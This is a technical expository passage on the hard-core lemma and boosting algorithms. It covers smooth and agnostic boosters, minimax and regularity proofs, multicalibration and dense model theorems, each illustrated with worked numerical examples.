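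Barak and colleagues run their algorithm for (4/γ²)·log(1/δ) + 1 rounds, which is about 1,200 in the example. The potential argument gives a bound of 26,667 rounds for Impagliazzo's procedure, so with constants included the improvement is a factor of about 22, not 133 as in the table. For a function that is hard for circuits of a billion gates, the hard-core measure now works against circuits of about 830,000 gates instead of 37,500. Freund had shown that every booster needs at least about log(1/δ)/γ² rounds, so only the constant was left to improve within this approach.

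### From the uniform distribution to any distribution

Impagliazzo's procedure starts with equal weights on all inputs, so on its own it boosts only under the uniform distribution, while a general boosting algorithm has to work for any distribution of examples. To handle other distributions, Klivans and Servedio draw a sample from the given distribution and run the procedure on the sample, starting with equal weights, until the vote is right on every example in it. If f comes from a sufficiently simple class of functions and the sample is large enough, the vote will also be right on most new examples.

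The number of rounds, on the order of 1/(γ²δ²), therefore grows quickly as δ shrinks. To be right on all of 1,000 examples, the vote needs an error rate below δ = 0.001. With γ = 0.1, 1/(γ²δ²) is then 100 million rounds, compared with about 700 for log(1/δ)/γ².

### What learning theory got back

Impagliazzo's procedure takes many rounds but keeps its weights tightly bounded, which was later useful for learning DNF formulas. A DNF formula is an OR of ANDs, such as "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and not x4)", and each AND is called a term. In 1984 Leslie Valiant asked whether such formulas can be learned efficiently from examples. Jeffrey Jackson's 1994 algorithm, the Harmonic Sieve, learns them in polynomial time when the inputs are uniformly distributed and the learner may ask for the formula's value on any input.

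Jackson's weak predictors are parities of some of the input bits. Klivans and Sherstov (2005), in *The Harmonic Sieve*, show why a good one always exists. If the formula has m terms, then under any distribution some term is true on at least 1/m of the weight on which the formula is true. The formula is true whenever that term is, so the two are correlated. The term is an average of parities with plus or minus signs, so at least one of these parities is as strongly correlated with the formula as the average is. If the formula is almost always false, a constant answer works instead, and a constant is the parity of no bits. Some parity therefore always has correlation at least 1/(2m + 1) with the formula. For ten terms this is 1/21, an advantage of about 0.024.

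The learner still has to find the parity, but the search method only finds correlations under the uniform distribution. Jackson's algorithm therefore replaces f with the function 2^n·D(x)·f(x), whose correlation with any parity under the uniform distribution equals the correlation of f with that parity under D. The search takes longer when the new function takes large values, and its largest magnitude is the maximum ratio of D(x) to the uniform probability 2^(-n). In Klivans and Servedio's analysis, the running time grows with the sixth power of this ratio.

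The running time therefore depends heavily on the boundedness of the booster. Jackson used boost-by-majority, whose ratio is about 1/δ², where δ is now the permitted error. The time for each search then grows as 1/δ¹², and the whole algorithm takes time of order n·m⁸/δ¹², ignoring logarithmic factors. With Impagliazzo's procedure the ratio is at most 1/δ, so the time for each search grows only as 1/δ⁶. The procedure needs 1/δ² times as many rounds, but the total is still lower, at n·m⁸/δ⁸. The combined booster needs few rounds and has an almost equally good bound on the ratio, which reduces the total to n·m⁸/δ⁶.

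At δ = 0.05, these savings are factors of 160,000 and 64 million, again without constants and logarithms. Klivans and Servedio presented them as progress towards an efficient implementation, since researchers considered the original algorithm impractical even though it ran in polynomial time. They also combined their booster with a faster search for parities by Nader Bshouty, Jackson and Christino Tamon. The resulting algorithm takes time of order r·m⁴/δ², where r is the number of variables in the smallest DNF formula for f, and was the fastest known at the time. Barak and colleagues later removed another factor of log⁶(1/δ) from the n·m⁸/δ⁶ version. This is the saving a booster with density δ instead of δ/log(1/δ) should give when the running time grows with the sixth power of 1/density.

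According to *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (2009), the constructions that reach density 2δ are also boosting algorithms for agnostic learning, in which the labels need not follow any function in the class and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best predictor in it. Such a booster can change the labels instead of the distribution of the inputs. In the equivalence Gopalan and colleagues describe, the booster draws x as before, rather than in proportion to M(x), and with probability 1 − M(x) replaces its label with a coin toss.

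In the ten-input run, the final measure gave weight 0.06 to each of the eight easy inputs. If we replace their labels with coin tosses 94 per cent of the time and keep the labels of a and b, both predictors have an accuracy of 52.4 per cent over all ten inputs. Their advantage of 0.024 is their advantage on the measure, about 0.097, multiplied by the measure's density, 0.248. A weak learner that works only under the uniform distribution can still be used for this kind of boosting, provided it tolerates the noisy labels.

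## Choosing a reweighting rule that does not chase a few inputs

AdaBoost (Freund and Schapire, 1997), the best-known boosting algorithm, puts no limit on the weight of a single example. After each round it rescales the weights so that the examples the new predictor got wrong hold exactly half the total. If the predictor was right on 60 per cent of the weight, the share held by its errors rises from 40 to 50 per cent, so the share of each misclassified example grows by a factor of 1.25.

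Suppose one of 1,000 examples has a wrong label. The weak learner returns predictors with 60 per cent accuracy that follow the true pattern, so they disagree with that label every time. That example's share of the weight rises from 0.1 per cent to 41 per cent in 27 rounds. After that, no predictor that disagrees with the label can be right on 60 per cent of the weight, so the weak learner must either fit the wrong label or fail.

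### What concentrated weights cost

A booster that concentrates its weight on a few inputs gives no useful hard-core set. If the most likely input has probability 0.41, the densest measure that gives this distribution has a total weight of 1/0.41, or about 2.4, however many inputs there are. On 40-bit strings, that is a density of about two in a trillion. If the weak learner fails on this distribution, we learn only that the function is hard on the equivalent of two or three inputs.

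Concentrating weight on a few inputs also makes the booster slow to run on a large domain. In *Optimally-Smooth Adaptive Boosting and Application to Agnostic Learning*, Gavinsky distinguishes boosting by sampling, which collects a fixed set of examples first, from boosting by filtering, which draws fresh examples and passes only some of them to the weak learner. If the filter keeps each example with probability equal to its weight, the fraction it keeps equals the density. It needs about 20 draws per kept example at a density of 0.05, and hundreds of billions at a density of two in a trillion.

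The third drawback is sensitivity to wrong labels. AdaBoost often does badly on noisy data, and Thomas Dietterich suggested that this happens because it puts a great deal of weight on a few noisy examples. In *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise*, Servedio took this as a reason to cap the weights.

### How much a cap protects

A booster is smooth if it never gives any example more than a fixed multiple of its uniform weight. If 1 per cent of the labels are corrupted and the multiple is 20, the corrupted examples can hold at most 20 per cent of the weight in any round. Servedio considers a weak learner that tolerates up to 10 per cent corrupted examples. This learner could fail with a multiple of 20, but a multiple of 10 keeps the corrupted weight within its limit in every round.

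The cap depends on how accurate the final predictor has to be. A booster that keeps its density at δ or more, and stops when its error falls below δ, has a cap of 1/δ. With a cap of 10, it guarantees only a 10 per cent error, which is ten times the 1 per cent corruption rate. Michael Kearns and Ming Li showed that for many classes of functions no algorithm can reach error ε if an adversary corrupts more than a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. For these classes, 1 per cent corruption rules out errors below about 1 per cent.

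### SmoothBoost

Servedio's SmoothBoost algorithm modifies Impagliazzo's procedure. It takes a target error δ, an advantage γ and a small number θ, which Servedio sets to γ/(2 + γ).

1. Give every example a score of 0 and a weight of 1.
2. Call the weak learner on the current weights.
3. Add 1 − θ to the score of every example the new predictor gets right, and subtract 1 + θ from the score of every example it gets wrong.
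4. Set the weight to 1 if the score is negative, and to (1 − γ) raised to half the score otherwise.
5. Stop when the density falls below δ, and return the majority vote. Otherwise go back to step 2.

With γ = 0.1, each right answer on an example with a positive score cuts that example's weight by about 5 per cent, whereas Impagliazzo's rule subtracts a fixed amount. With δ = 0.05, this change lowers the guaranteed number of rounds from 26,667 to about 4,200.

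SmoothBoost also guarantees that the final vote has a margin above θ on all but a δ fraction of the examples. The margin on an example is the fraction of predictors that are right on it minus the fraction that are wrong. If the margin is at most θ, the example's final score is zero or negative, so its weight is 1. The fraction of such examples is therefore at most the density, which is below δ when the algorithm stops.

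Servedio used this margin to learn linear threshold functions, whose output depends on whether a weighted sum of the input's coordinates is positive. In his noise model, an adversary replaces a fraction of the examples with arbitrary inputs and labels. The weak learner multiplies each input by its label, +1 or −1, and uses the weighted average of the results to estimate the direction of the true boundary.

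Let μ be the smallest distance of a clean example from the boundary, scaled so that the largest possible distance is 1. Each unit of weight on clean examples moves the average at least μ in the right direction, and each unit on corrupted examples moves it back by at most 1. For a final error of ε, Servedio sets δ to ε/4, so the cap is 4/ε. If corrupted examples make up at most εμ/16 of the sample, they hold at most μ/4 of the weight. The clean examples contribute at least 3μ/4 and the corrupted ones take away at most μ/4, so the weak learner keeps an advantage of at least μ/4 in every round.

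The argument works for noise rates up to εμ/32, which leaves room for an unlucky sample. With ε = 0.05 and μ = 0.1, this is one example in 6,400, far below the limit of nearly 5 per cent in Kearns and Li's theorem. The rate is about the same as for the Perceptron, an older algorithm that updates its guess after each mistake. Servedio also showed that no booster can improve the cap by more than a constant factor. If the cap were 64 times tighter, the same argument would give a way to solve a small learning problem at noise rate 2ε, which Kearns and Li proved impossible.

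Servedio ended his SmoothBoost paper by asking for a booster that is as smooth as SmoothBoost but needs only about as many rounds as AdaBoost. Barak and colleagues later gave one.

### Scaling the weights back up

The algorithm starts with a weight of δ on every input and multiplies the weight by 1 − γ wherever the new circuit is right. This lowers the density below δ, so the algorithm then multiplies all the weights by the smallest common factor c that restores the density after any weight above 1 is cut back to 1.

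Suppose there are ten inputs, δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.2. One hard input has weight 0.95 and the other nine have weight 0.45 each, for a total of 5. If a circuit is right on only those nine, their weights fall to 0.36 each and the total falls to 4.19. Multiplying every weight by 5/4.19 ≈ 1.19 would raise the hard input's weight to 1.13, and cutting it back to 1 would leave the total below 5. The factor therefore has to be 1.235, which gives the nine a weight of 0.444 each and the hard input a weight of 1. If the next circuit makes the same error, the weights do not change. The hard input then has a fifth of the total weight, twice its uniform share, and it can never have more because its weight is capped at 1 and the total stays at 5.

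Among all measures of density at least δ, this one is the closest to the unscaled weights in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far apart two weightings are. Moving to this closest measure is called a Bregman projection. The proof relies on the fact that projecting onto a convex set never increases the distance to any point in the set.

Suppose the final majority vote errs on a set E of density δ. Each new circuit is right on at least a fraction 1/2 + γ of the current weight, but on E the circuits are right at most half the time on average, because a majority vote errs only where at least half of them err. Lowering the weights wherever circuits are right therefore moves the measure towards E. Per unit of weight, the distance to E starts at log(1/δ) and falls by at least γ²/2 per round on average. The projection cannot undo this, because E itself has density δ. For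 δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the distance starts at 3.0 and, after allowing for errors in the projection, falls by at least 0.0025 per round. It would be negative after about 1,200 rounds, which is impossible, so by then the vote must err on less than a fraction δ of the inputs.

### Making it work for uniform algorithms

A uniform algorithm cannot store a weight for each of 2^n inputs or add the weights up, so Barak and colleagues compute each weight only when it is needed. To find the weight of an input x, the algorithm looks up f(x), runs all the earlier circuits on x and repeats the multiplications and cuts in order. It finds c by binary search between 1 and 1 + 2γ, estimating the density for each value it tries from the average weight of randomly drawn inputs.

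The projection is slightly wrong because it uses a density estimated from samples. The proof allows the total weight to be too high by a fraction γ²/4, which halves the guaranteed progress per round. Estimating the density this accurately takes about 1/(δγ⁴) samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is 200,000 in the running example.

The result is a uniform hard-core lemma. If an efficient algorithm can produce, for every input length and every measure of density δ, a circuit with advantage γ, then another efficient algorithm produces a circuit that is correct on at least a 1 − δ fraction of inputs. Holenstein had already proved a uniform version, but the size of his final circuit grew polynomially in 1/δ rather than with log(1/δ), and he needed a complicated procedure to keep the measure dense enough.

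The uniform lemma gives a weaker hardness guarantee than the lemma for circuits. Impagliazzo's measure is hard for all small circuits at once. In the uniform lemma, if no efficient algorithm can compute f on 1 − δ of the inputs, then every algorithm that tries to produce circuits with an advantage fails on some dense measure, but the measure may be different for each algorithm. The algorithm also needs the value of f on inputs of its choice, so the lemma does not apply directly when nobody can compute those values.

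### Changing the labels instead of the weights

A cap does not protect against every kind of noise. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied boosters that lower a convex penalty on the examples step by step, a broad class that includes AdaBoost. For any such booster and any nonzero rate of random label errors, they constructed a simple data set that the booster learns when the labels are correct, but on which it does no better than guessing once the errors are added. The result does not extend to every booster, since Kalai and Servedio, in *Boosting in the Presence of Noise*, had already modified one of a different design so that its error comes arbitrarily close to the noise rate.

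Agnostic boosting makes no assumption about the labels. In *Potential-Based Agnostic Boosting*, Kalai and Kanade compute capped weights and apply them by relabelling, so that an example of weight w keeps its label with probability w and otherwise gets a uniformly random label.

The weak learner has to work only on the original distribution of inputs, but it must find a predictor with some advantage whenever the class contains one, however the labels were generated. Kalai and Kanade give this stronger requirement as one reason why Long and Servedio's result does not apply. The other reason is that their booster has an extra step for when the weak learner finds nothing useful. The current vote is then either close to the best possible or worse than guessing on the relabelled data, and in the second case the booster adds the vote's negation, which has an advantage.

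The experiments show little practical gain. They compared AdaBoost, the new booster and MadaBoost, a version of AdaBoost with capped weights, on eight standard data sets. The weak predictors were decision stumps, which look at a single feature. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, the average error rates were 31.2 per cent for AdaBoost, 30.4 for MadaBoost and 30.5 for the new booster. On the data set with the largest gap, AdaBoost had an error rate of 32 per cent and the other two about 28. A stump can hardly fit one wrong label, which may be why AdaBoost suffered so little. Relabelling by coin toss did much worse than giving each example both labels with fractional weights, so the reported results use fractional weights.

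### Why twice the density means half the error

Feldman independently found a similar algorithm in *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* and explained how it relates to the optimal hard-core density of 2δ. Suppose the best predictor in the class disagrees with 10 per cent of the labels. On a measure of density d, those disagreements have weight at most 0.1 out of a total of d, so the predictor is right on weight at least d − 0.1. Guessing is right on d/2, so the predictor beats guessing whenever d is above 0.2. If the weak learner needs a lead of 0.01 over guessing, it keeps working down to density 0.22.

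Older hard-core constructions end with an error equal to their density, which is 22 per cent here. Constructions with optimal density, such as Holenstein's, end with an error of half their density, or 11 per cent, which is within one percentage point of the best predictor's error. Any optimal hard-core construction therefore gives an agnostic booster that approaches the best error, while a construction that loses the factor of 2 stops at about twice the best error.

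Conversely, an agnostic booster yields a hard-core measure of nearly optimal density. In Feldman's construction, every input on which the current vote is wrong has weight 1. An extra step ensures that the negated vote has almost no advantage on the measure, so nearly as much weight lies on inputs where the vote is right. The density is therefore almost twice the vote's error. For a final error of 5 per cent, the cap on the factor by which any input's probability can grow is just over 10 instead of 20, so corrupted examples that make up 1 per cent of the data can hold only about 10 per cent of the weight.

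The table compares guarantees for δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1 when the labels are clean enough for the weak learner to succeed in every round. Gavinsky's booster, AdaFlat, also modifies Impagliazzo's procedure, but it sets the size of each step from the weak learner's actual advantage, so it doesn't need γ in advance.

| Booster | Calls to the weak learner, at most | Cap relative to uniform weight | Most weight on 1% of examples |
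|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 150 | none | no useful bound |
| Impagliazzo | 26,667 | 20 | 20% |
| AdaFlat | 10,000 | 20 | 20% |
| SmoothBoost | 4,216 | 20 | 20% |
| Barak and colleagues | 1,200 | 20 | 20% |
| Feldman, reweighting version | 6,000 | about 10 | about 10% |

Barak and colleagues can also reach the tighter cap by adding a final step from Holenstein that halves the error, but the result is no longer a plain majority vote.

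### Changing the function

Prairie and Tan (2026), in *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes*, change the function to be learned instead of reweighting the inputs. They draw k inputs, label the group with the XOR of the k labels, and train the weak learner on such groups. A decoding algorithm turns the resulting weak predictor for the XOR into a short list of candidate predictors for f, at least one of which is accurate. They then test the candidates on fresh examples to find an accurate one.

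The method calls the weak learner once, and the learner only has to work under the uniform distribution. For a final error of ε, the class of functions must contain the XOR of k copies of any of its members, where k is of order log(1/γ)/ε. Ignoring constants, that is about 46 copies for γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. An older method by Dan Boneh and Richard Lipton needed on the order of 1/(γ²ε) copies, or 2,000 for the same values.

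This does not contradict Freund's theorem that boosting needs about log(1/ε)/γ² rounds, because his hard case is a class containing a single random function for each input length, which has no such structure. Each call to the weak learner takes more computation because its inputs are k times as long. The method suits rich classes such as small constant-depth circuits. Classes without the XOR property still need a smooth or agnostic booster.

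### The cost in samples

Boosting needs labelled examples as well as rounds. Blanc and colleagues studied how many it takes to reach 99 per cent accuracy when a weak learner needs m examples for advantage γ. If the weak learner works on every distribution, order m/γ examples are enough. If it works only on smooth distributions, there are classes for which every algorithm needs order m/γ², up to logarithmic factors. With γ = 0.01, the multiplier on m is 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

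The first bound holds because a weak learner that works on every distribution can exist only for a fairly simple class. Suppose the class can label some set of d inputs in every possible way. A learner given m examples from this set has at most m of the d labels and must guess the others, so its advantage is at most m/(2d). Since it must have advantage γ even here, d is at most m/(2γ). By a standard theorem of learning theory, order d examples are enough for 99 per cent accuracy. This argument fails for a weak learner restricted to smooth distributions, because it need not have any advantage on a small set of d inputs.

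For the second bound, Blanc and colleagues built a class in which weak learning takes few examples but strong learning takes many. An input consists of k blocks, with k about 1/γ². Each block selects one answer from its own unknown table of m answers, and the function's value is the majority of the k selected answers. An accurate learner has to know most of the k tables, which hold km bits in total. Each example reveals one bit, so the learner needs on the order of km examples, or m/γ².

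A weak learner needs only about m examples, because each example gives a clue about one entry in every table at once. Each clue is weak, since with about 10,000 blocks the majority agrees with any particular block's answer only 50.4 per cent of the time. But filling in all the tables with these clues and adding up the answers gives an advantage of about 1/√k, ignoring logarithms. Under a non-uniform distribution, some blocks can mislead the learner, and the errors in different blocks can be correlated. Smoothness ensures that the clues still help on average over the blocks, and comparing the total with a random threshold instead of zero handles the correlation.

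Smooth boosters need more examples in this comparison because they assume less about the weak learner. Existing smooth boosters already achieve the factor of 1/γ² with fast algorithms, so a cleverer algorithm could improve on them by at most logarithmic factors.

Da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues reduced agnostic boosting to the noiseless case in *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (2025), and their algorithm needs far fewer samples than earlier methods. According to *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (2026), they also proved a lower bound that their algorithm matches up to logarithmic factors, but the algorithm is slow. The 2026 paper gives the first algorithm that nearly matches the bound and runs in time polynomial in the sample size when the other parameters are fixed.

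Without the smoothness restriction, the known efficient boosters use m/γ² examples, and the method that needs only m/γ is not efficient. Blanc and colleagues ask whether an efficient booster can reach m/γ when the weak learner works on every distribution, and this question is still open. If none can, efficient boosting would need more examples than boosting with unlimited computation.

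## Proving existence by minimax, regularity and calibration

The boosting proof builds a hard-core measure round by round. Impagliazzo's 1995 paper gave a second proof, due to Noam Nisan, that has no rounds and treats the lemma as a game.

### A game between measures and circuits

An adversary chooses a measure of density at least δ, and the other player chooses a circuit of size s′. The score is the circuit's accuracy on inputs drawn according to the measure, which the adversary wants to keep low. Both players may choose at random. This helps the circuit player, because a mixture of circuits can do well where no single circuit does, but it does not help the adversary. An average of smooth distributions is itself smooth, so any mixture of dense measures is equivalent to one dense measure. The game uses measures rather than sets because an average of uniform distributions on different sets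 is usually not uniform on any set.

By the minimax theorem, the game has a value v. The adversary has a measure on which no circuit's accuracy exceeds v, and the circuit player has a mixture whose accuracy is at least v on every dense measure. If v is at most 1/2 + γ, the adversary's measure is hard-core and the proof is finished.

If v is larger than 1/2 + γ, some mixture of circuits has accuracy above 1/2 + γ on every dense measure. Call an input bad if a circuit drawn from this mixture is right on it with probability at most 1/2 + γ. Bad inputs must make up less than a fraction δ of all inputs, since otherwise the adversary could put all the weight on them and hold the accuracy to at most 1/2 + γ. On any other input, the majority vote of k circuits drawn independently from the mixture is wrong with probability at most exp(−2γ²k). Once k exceeds n·ln 2/(2γ²), this probability is below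 2^−n, so the expected number of errors outside the bad inputs is below 1. Some choice of k circuits therefore has a majority vote that errs only on bad inputs, which are less than a fraction δ of all inputs. If the vote fits into s gates, this contradicts the δ-hardness of f.

For 40-bit inputs and γ = 0.1, the vote needs 1,387 circuits. This is close to the 1,200 rounds of Barak and colleagues at δ = 0.05, but the number of circuits grows with n. Lowering the density the adversary must keep from 0.05 to 0.045 removes the dependence on n. Fewer than 4.5 per cent of inputs are then bad, and a vote of 265 circuits errs on average on at most another 0.5 per cent, so the total error stays below 5 per cent.

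In the earlier example with ten inputs, one predictor errs only on a and the other only on b. The circuit player's best mixture is a coin toss between the two predictors, which is right half the time on a and b and always right on the other eight inputs. The adversary's best measure gives a and b full weight and spreads the rest of its weight evenly over the other eight. For a density d of at least 0.2, the value of the game is therefore 1 − 0.1/d. This equals 60 per cent at d = 0.25, so no denser measure limits both predictors to an advantage of 0.1. The boosting run on this example stopped at a density of 0.248.

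Nisan's proof is short, but it gives no practical way to find the measure. The adversary's best strategy is the solution to a linear programme with a variable for each of the 2^n inputs. The proof also does not yield a uniform lemma like that of Barak and colleagues, because it does not guarantee that a single algorithm can produce the mixtures for all input lengths. Boosting can be seen as playing the game approximately. In each round, the weak learner chooses a circuit for the current measure, and the booster then reweights the inputs based on the circuits chosen so far.

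The advantage of the minimax proof is that it works for any finite class of predictors and any closed convex set of distributions for the adversary to choose from.

### A simple function that passes the same tests

A third kind of proof starts by approximating the function. In 2009, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan showed in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* that, for a given class of tests, any bounded function, however complex, can be approximated by a simple function built from a few of those tests, so that no test in the class can easily tell the two apart.

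The complexity-theoretic regularity lemma applies to any function g with values between 0 and 1 and any class of tests that map each input to +1 or −1. For any tolerance ε > 0, there is a function h with values between 0 and 1, called a simulator, such that the average of T(x)·(g(x) − h(x)) lies between −ε and ε for every test T in the class. The simulator uses on the order of 1/ε² tests and some simple arithmetic. The lemma is named after Szemerédi's theorem that any large graph resembles a union of a bounded number of random-looking pieces.

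The simulator can be built step by step:

1. Start with h(x) = 1/2 for every input.
2. If the average of T(x)·(g(x) − h(x)) is above ε for some test T, add ε·T(x) to h(x). If it is below −ε, subtract ε·T(x) instead.
3. Cut any value of h that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end, and return to step 2.

The mean squared difference between g and h is at most 1/4 at the start. Each update removes more than 2ε² from it and adds back at most ε², so it falls by more than ε². The cutting in step 3 never increases it. There are therefore at most 1/(4ε²) updates, or 2,500 for ε = 0.01.

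A simulator can be far from g on individual inputs. Suppose g is again the function that equals a random function when the first five bits are 0 and is 0 otherwise. The function that is 1/2 on the random part and 0 elsewhere is a simulator for g, because no small circuit's output correlates noticeably with the random bits. If we read each value of the simulator as the probability that a coin gives 1, the lemma means that no small circuit can distinguish the true labels from tosses of these coins.

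If g describes a smooth distribution, Trevisan and colleagues can use h to sample efficiently from an equally smooth distribution that small circuits cannot distinguish from the original. This works even when the original is hard-core, but the new distribution need not be hard-core, because checking hardness requires the values of f, which small circuits cannot compute.

The simulator is larger than the tests it fools, but Dwork and Tankala (2025) showed in *Supersimulators* that it doesn't always have to be. Every yes/no function, even a randomized one, has a polynomial-size simulator that fools polynomially larger circuits up to any constant advantage. Lower bounds on simulator size rule this out if the size of the tests is fixed in advance, so Dwork and Tankala let that size depend on the function, up to a limit that is the same for every function.

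### From the simulator to a hard-core measure

Trevisan and colleagues derived the hard-core lemma by applying the regularity lemma to a function f with values 0 and 1. They used the measure M(x) = |f(x) − h(x)|, where h is the simulator, so an input has high weight when h(x) is far from f(x).

The measure M has density at least δ. A rule that picks a threshold r uniformly between 0 and 1 and answers 1 whenever h(x) is above r errs on x with probability |f(x) − h(x)|, so its average error is the density of M. If the density were below δ, some fixed threshold would give a circuit with error below δ, contradicting the hardness of f.

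The measure is also hard for every test. If we recode the values of f as +1 and −1, M(x) times the recoded value equals f(x) − h(x), since it is 1 − h(x) when f(x) = 1 and −h(x) when f(x) = 0. By the regularity lemma, no test has a correlation above ε with f(x) − h(x). Dividing by the density of M, which is at least δ, bounds each test's correlation on M by ε/δ and its advantage by ε/(2δ).

For an advantage of γ, we can set ε = 2γδ. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, ε is 0.01 and the simulator needs at most 2,500 tests. If f is hard for circuits of a billion gates, M is hard for circuits of nearly 400,000 gates. This size is between the 37,500 gates from Impagliazzo's procedure and the 830,000 from the algorithm of Barak and colleagues.

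The proof gives density δ, while the best possible guarantee is 2δ. For example, let h be 0 on one half of the inputs and 1 on the other. Let f differ from h on 1 per cent of each half, in a pattern that no small circuit can predict, and assume that the tests cannot tell the halves apart. Then h passes every test, because its errors in the two halves cancel out. M has weight 1 on the disagreements and 0 elsewhere, so its density is 1 per cent, and it cannot be scaled up because its nonzero weights are already at their maximum.

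The values of h are slightly wrong in this example, because f is 1 on 1 per cent of the inputs where h is 0. If we change h's values from 0 and 1 to 0.01 and 0.99, M has weight 0.99 on the disagreements and 0.01 elsewhere, an average of 0.0198. Dividing by 0.99 makes the largest weight 1 and raises the density to 2 per cent. To get density 2δ in general, f has to average v over the inputs where h equals v, for each value v that h takes.

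### Multicalibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days when she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast. In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced multicalibration as a fairness requirement for prediction algorithms. It requires predictions to be correct on average at each predicted value within each of many overlapping groups of people. A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that predictions be correct on average within each group, so a model can overestimate the risk for some members and underestimate it for others.

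Casacuberta and colleagues noticed that multiaccuracy, with the groups as tests, is the condition in the regularity lemma. They asked what the lemma's applications gain if multicalibration replaces multiaccuracy. A multicalibrated predictor divides the inputs into about 1/ε pieces, one for each predicted value, and is built from about 1/ε² tests. Within each piece, the tests can barely distinguish f's values from repeated tosses of a single biased coin. The guarantee does not cover very small pieces, but their total share of the inputs can be made negligible.

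Let b be the share of the less common answer in a piece. Giving weight 1 to every input with that answer and weight b/(1 − b) to all the others makes the two answers equally likely, and the density within the piece is 2b. The construction for a single circuit similarly combined the circuit's errors with an equal number of inputs it got right. But in a multicalibrated piece, no test can distinguish inputs with one answer from inputs with the other, so the resulting measure is hard for all the tests at once.

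This argument works for every function f, hard or easy, although an easy function has a tiny b in most pieces. Suppose f is always 0 on half of the inputs. On another 40 per cent of inputs, f takes its less common value 2 per cent of the time, and on the last 10 per cent it does so 30 per cent of the time. The local hard-core measures then have densities of 0, 4 and 60 per cent. Combining them gives a measure of density 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 7.6 per cent.

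The hardness assumption is needed only for a lower bound on this combined density. A circuit can find which piece an input is in and output the more common value of f on that piece. In the example, this circuit errs on 3.8 per cent of inputs, exactly half the combined density. If f is δ-hard for circuits of this size, the error is at least δ, so the combined density is at least 2δ, apart from small corrections for pieces that are too small or too one-sided.

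The hardness guarantee is weaker in one-sided pieces, because the advantage of a test on the local measure is at most ε/(2b(1 − b)). With ε = 0.001, the bound is about 0.24 percentage points in the piece where b is 30 per cent and 2.6 points where b is 2 per cent. If b were 0.05 per cent, the bound would be about 1 and therefore trivial.

The pieces show roughly where a function is hard. In the example, 79 per cent of the weight lies in a tenth of the inputs, and a fairly small circuit can recognise that tenth. But small circuits cannot recognise which inputs in that tenth have the less common answer.

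### Dense models of sparse sets

Ben Green, Terence Tao and Tamar Ziegler proved a number theory result with a similar structure, now called the dense model theorem. *Dense Subsets of Pseudorandom Sets* (Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues, 2008) states it roughly as follows. Let R be a set that the tests cannot distinguish from the whole domain, and let D be a dense subset of R. Then the whole domain has a dense subset that the tests cannot distinguish from D.

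For example, if R contains one string in a million and D contains a tenth of R, then D contains only one string in ten million. Even so, there is a set containing about a tenth of all strings that no test distinguishes from D. Green and Tao needed this result to prove that the primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions. The primes become rarer among larger integers, but they are dense within a suitable random-looking set.

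The regularity lemma implies the dense model theorem, and the multicalibration proof by Casacuberta and colleagues shows the connection with hard-core sets. They draw a string from D half the time and from the whole domain half the time, and label it by its source. Multicalibration divides the strings into pieces within which the tests cannot tell the two labels apart. To build the model, they choose a piece with the probability that D assigns to it, then pick a uniformly random string from that piece.

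The model is dense because a simple circuit can recognise each piece. If D is a fraction δ of R, then D falls in each piece at most 1/δ times as often as R does. R falls in each piece about as often as a uniform string does, since otherwise that circuit would distinguish them. The model therefore gives no string much more than 1/δ times its uniform probability. This argument needs R to be pseudorandom against somewhat larger circuits than the ones the model has to fool, just as the hard-core lemma needs hardness against larger circuits.

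Reingold and colleagues also used a partition to prove a version of the hard-core lemma with density 2δ, but their partition's complexity was exponential in 1/ε and 1/δ. Multicalibration algorithms merge pieces as well as splitting them, which keeps the complexity polynomial.

### Hiding the labels with noise

Gopalan and colleagues built a general theory of hardness on the relabelling that agnostic boosters use. A masking channel randomly changes labels, with a probability that may depend on the input, so that no predictor in a given class can tell the results from coin tosses. A hard-core measure M gives a masking channel that flips the label of x with probability (1 − M(x))/2. If M has density 2δ, the channel flips a fraction 1/2 − δ of the labels on average.

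Conversely, if some masking channel flips so few labels, then f is hard. Let C be a predictor in the class with error rate e. The noisy labels differ from the true ones on a fraction 1/2 − δ of inputs, so C disagrees with the noisy labels on at most a fraction e + 1/2 − δ. But C must disagree with them about half the time, because the class cannot distinguish them from coin tosses, so e is at least about δ. In the ten-input example, replacing the labels of the eight easy inputs with coin tosses flips 40 per cent of all labels on average, so every predictor in the class has an error rate of at least 10 per cent.

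### Why the hinge loss gives the factor of 2

Gopalan and colleagues characterise the least noisy masking channel through a learning problem. Let each label f(x) be +1 or −1, and let c(x) be a weighted sum of predictors. The hinge loss of c on x is 1 − c(x)·f(x), or zero if that is negative. The loss is 0 when c(x) has the same sign as f(x) and an absolute value of at least 1. It is 1 when c(x) is 0, and greater than 1 when c(x) has the wrong sign.

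In their theorem for two labels, the quantity to minimize is the average hinge loss plus ε times the sum of the absolute weights in c. Its smallest possible value equals the largest density of a measure M for which the average of M(x)·C(x)·f(x) over all inputs is between −ε and ε for every predictor C.

Both quantities equal 0.25 in the ten-input example with ε = 0.05. Giving each predictor a weight of 1/2 makes the sum 0 on a and b and exactly right on the other eight inputs, so the average hinge loss is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.05. The measure with weight 1 on a and b and 1/16 on each of the other eight also has density 0.25, and both predictors meet the limit exactly.

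One direction of the theorem follows from averaging the identity M(x) = M(x)(1 − c(x)f(x)) + M(x)c(x)f(x) over x. The left side averages to the density. On the right, the average of the first term is at most the average hinge loss because M never exceeds 1, and the average of the second is at most the penalty. The other direction uses convex duality, which generalises the minimax theorem in Nisan's proof.

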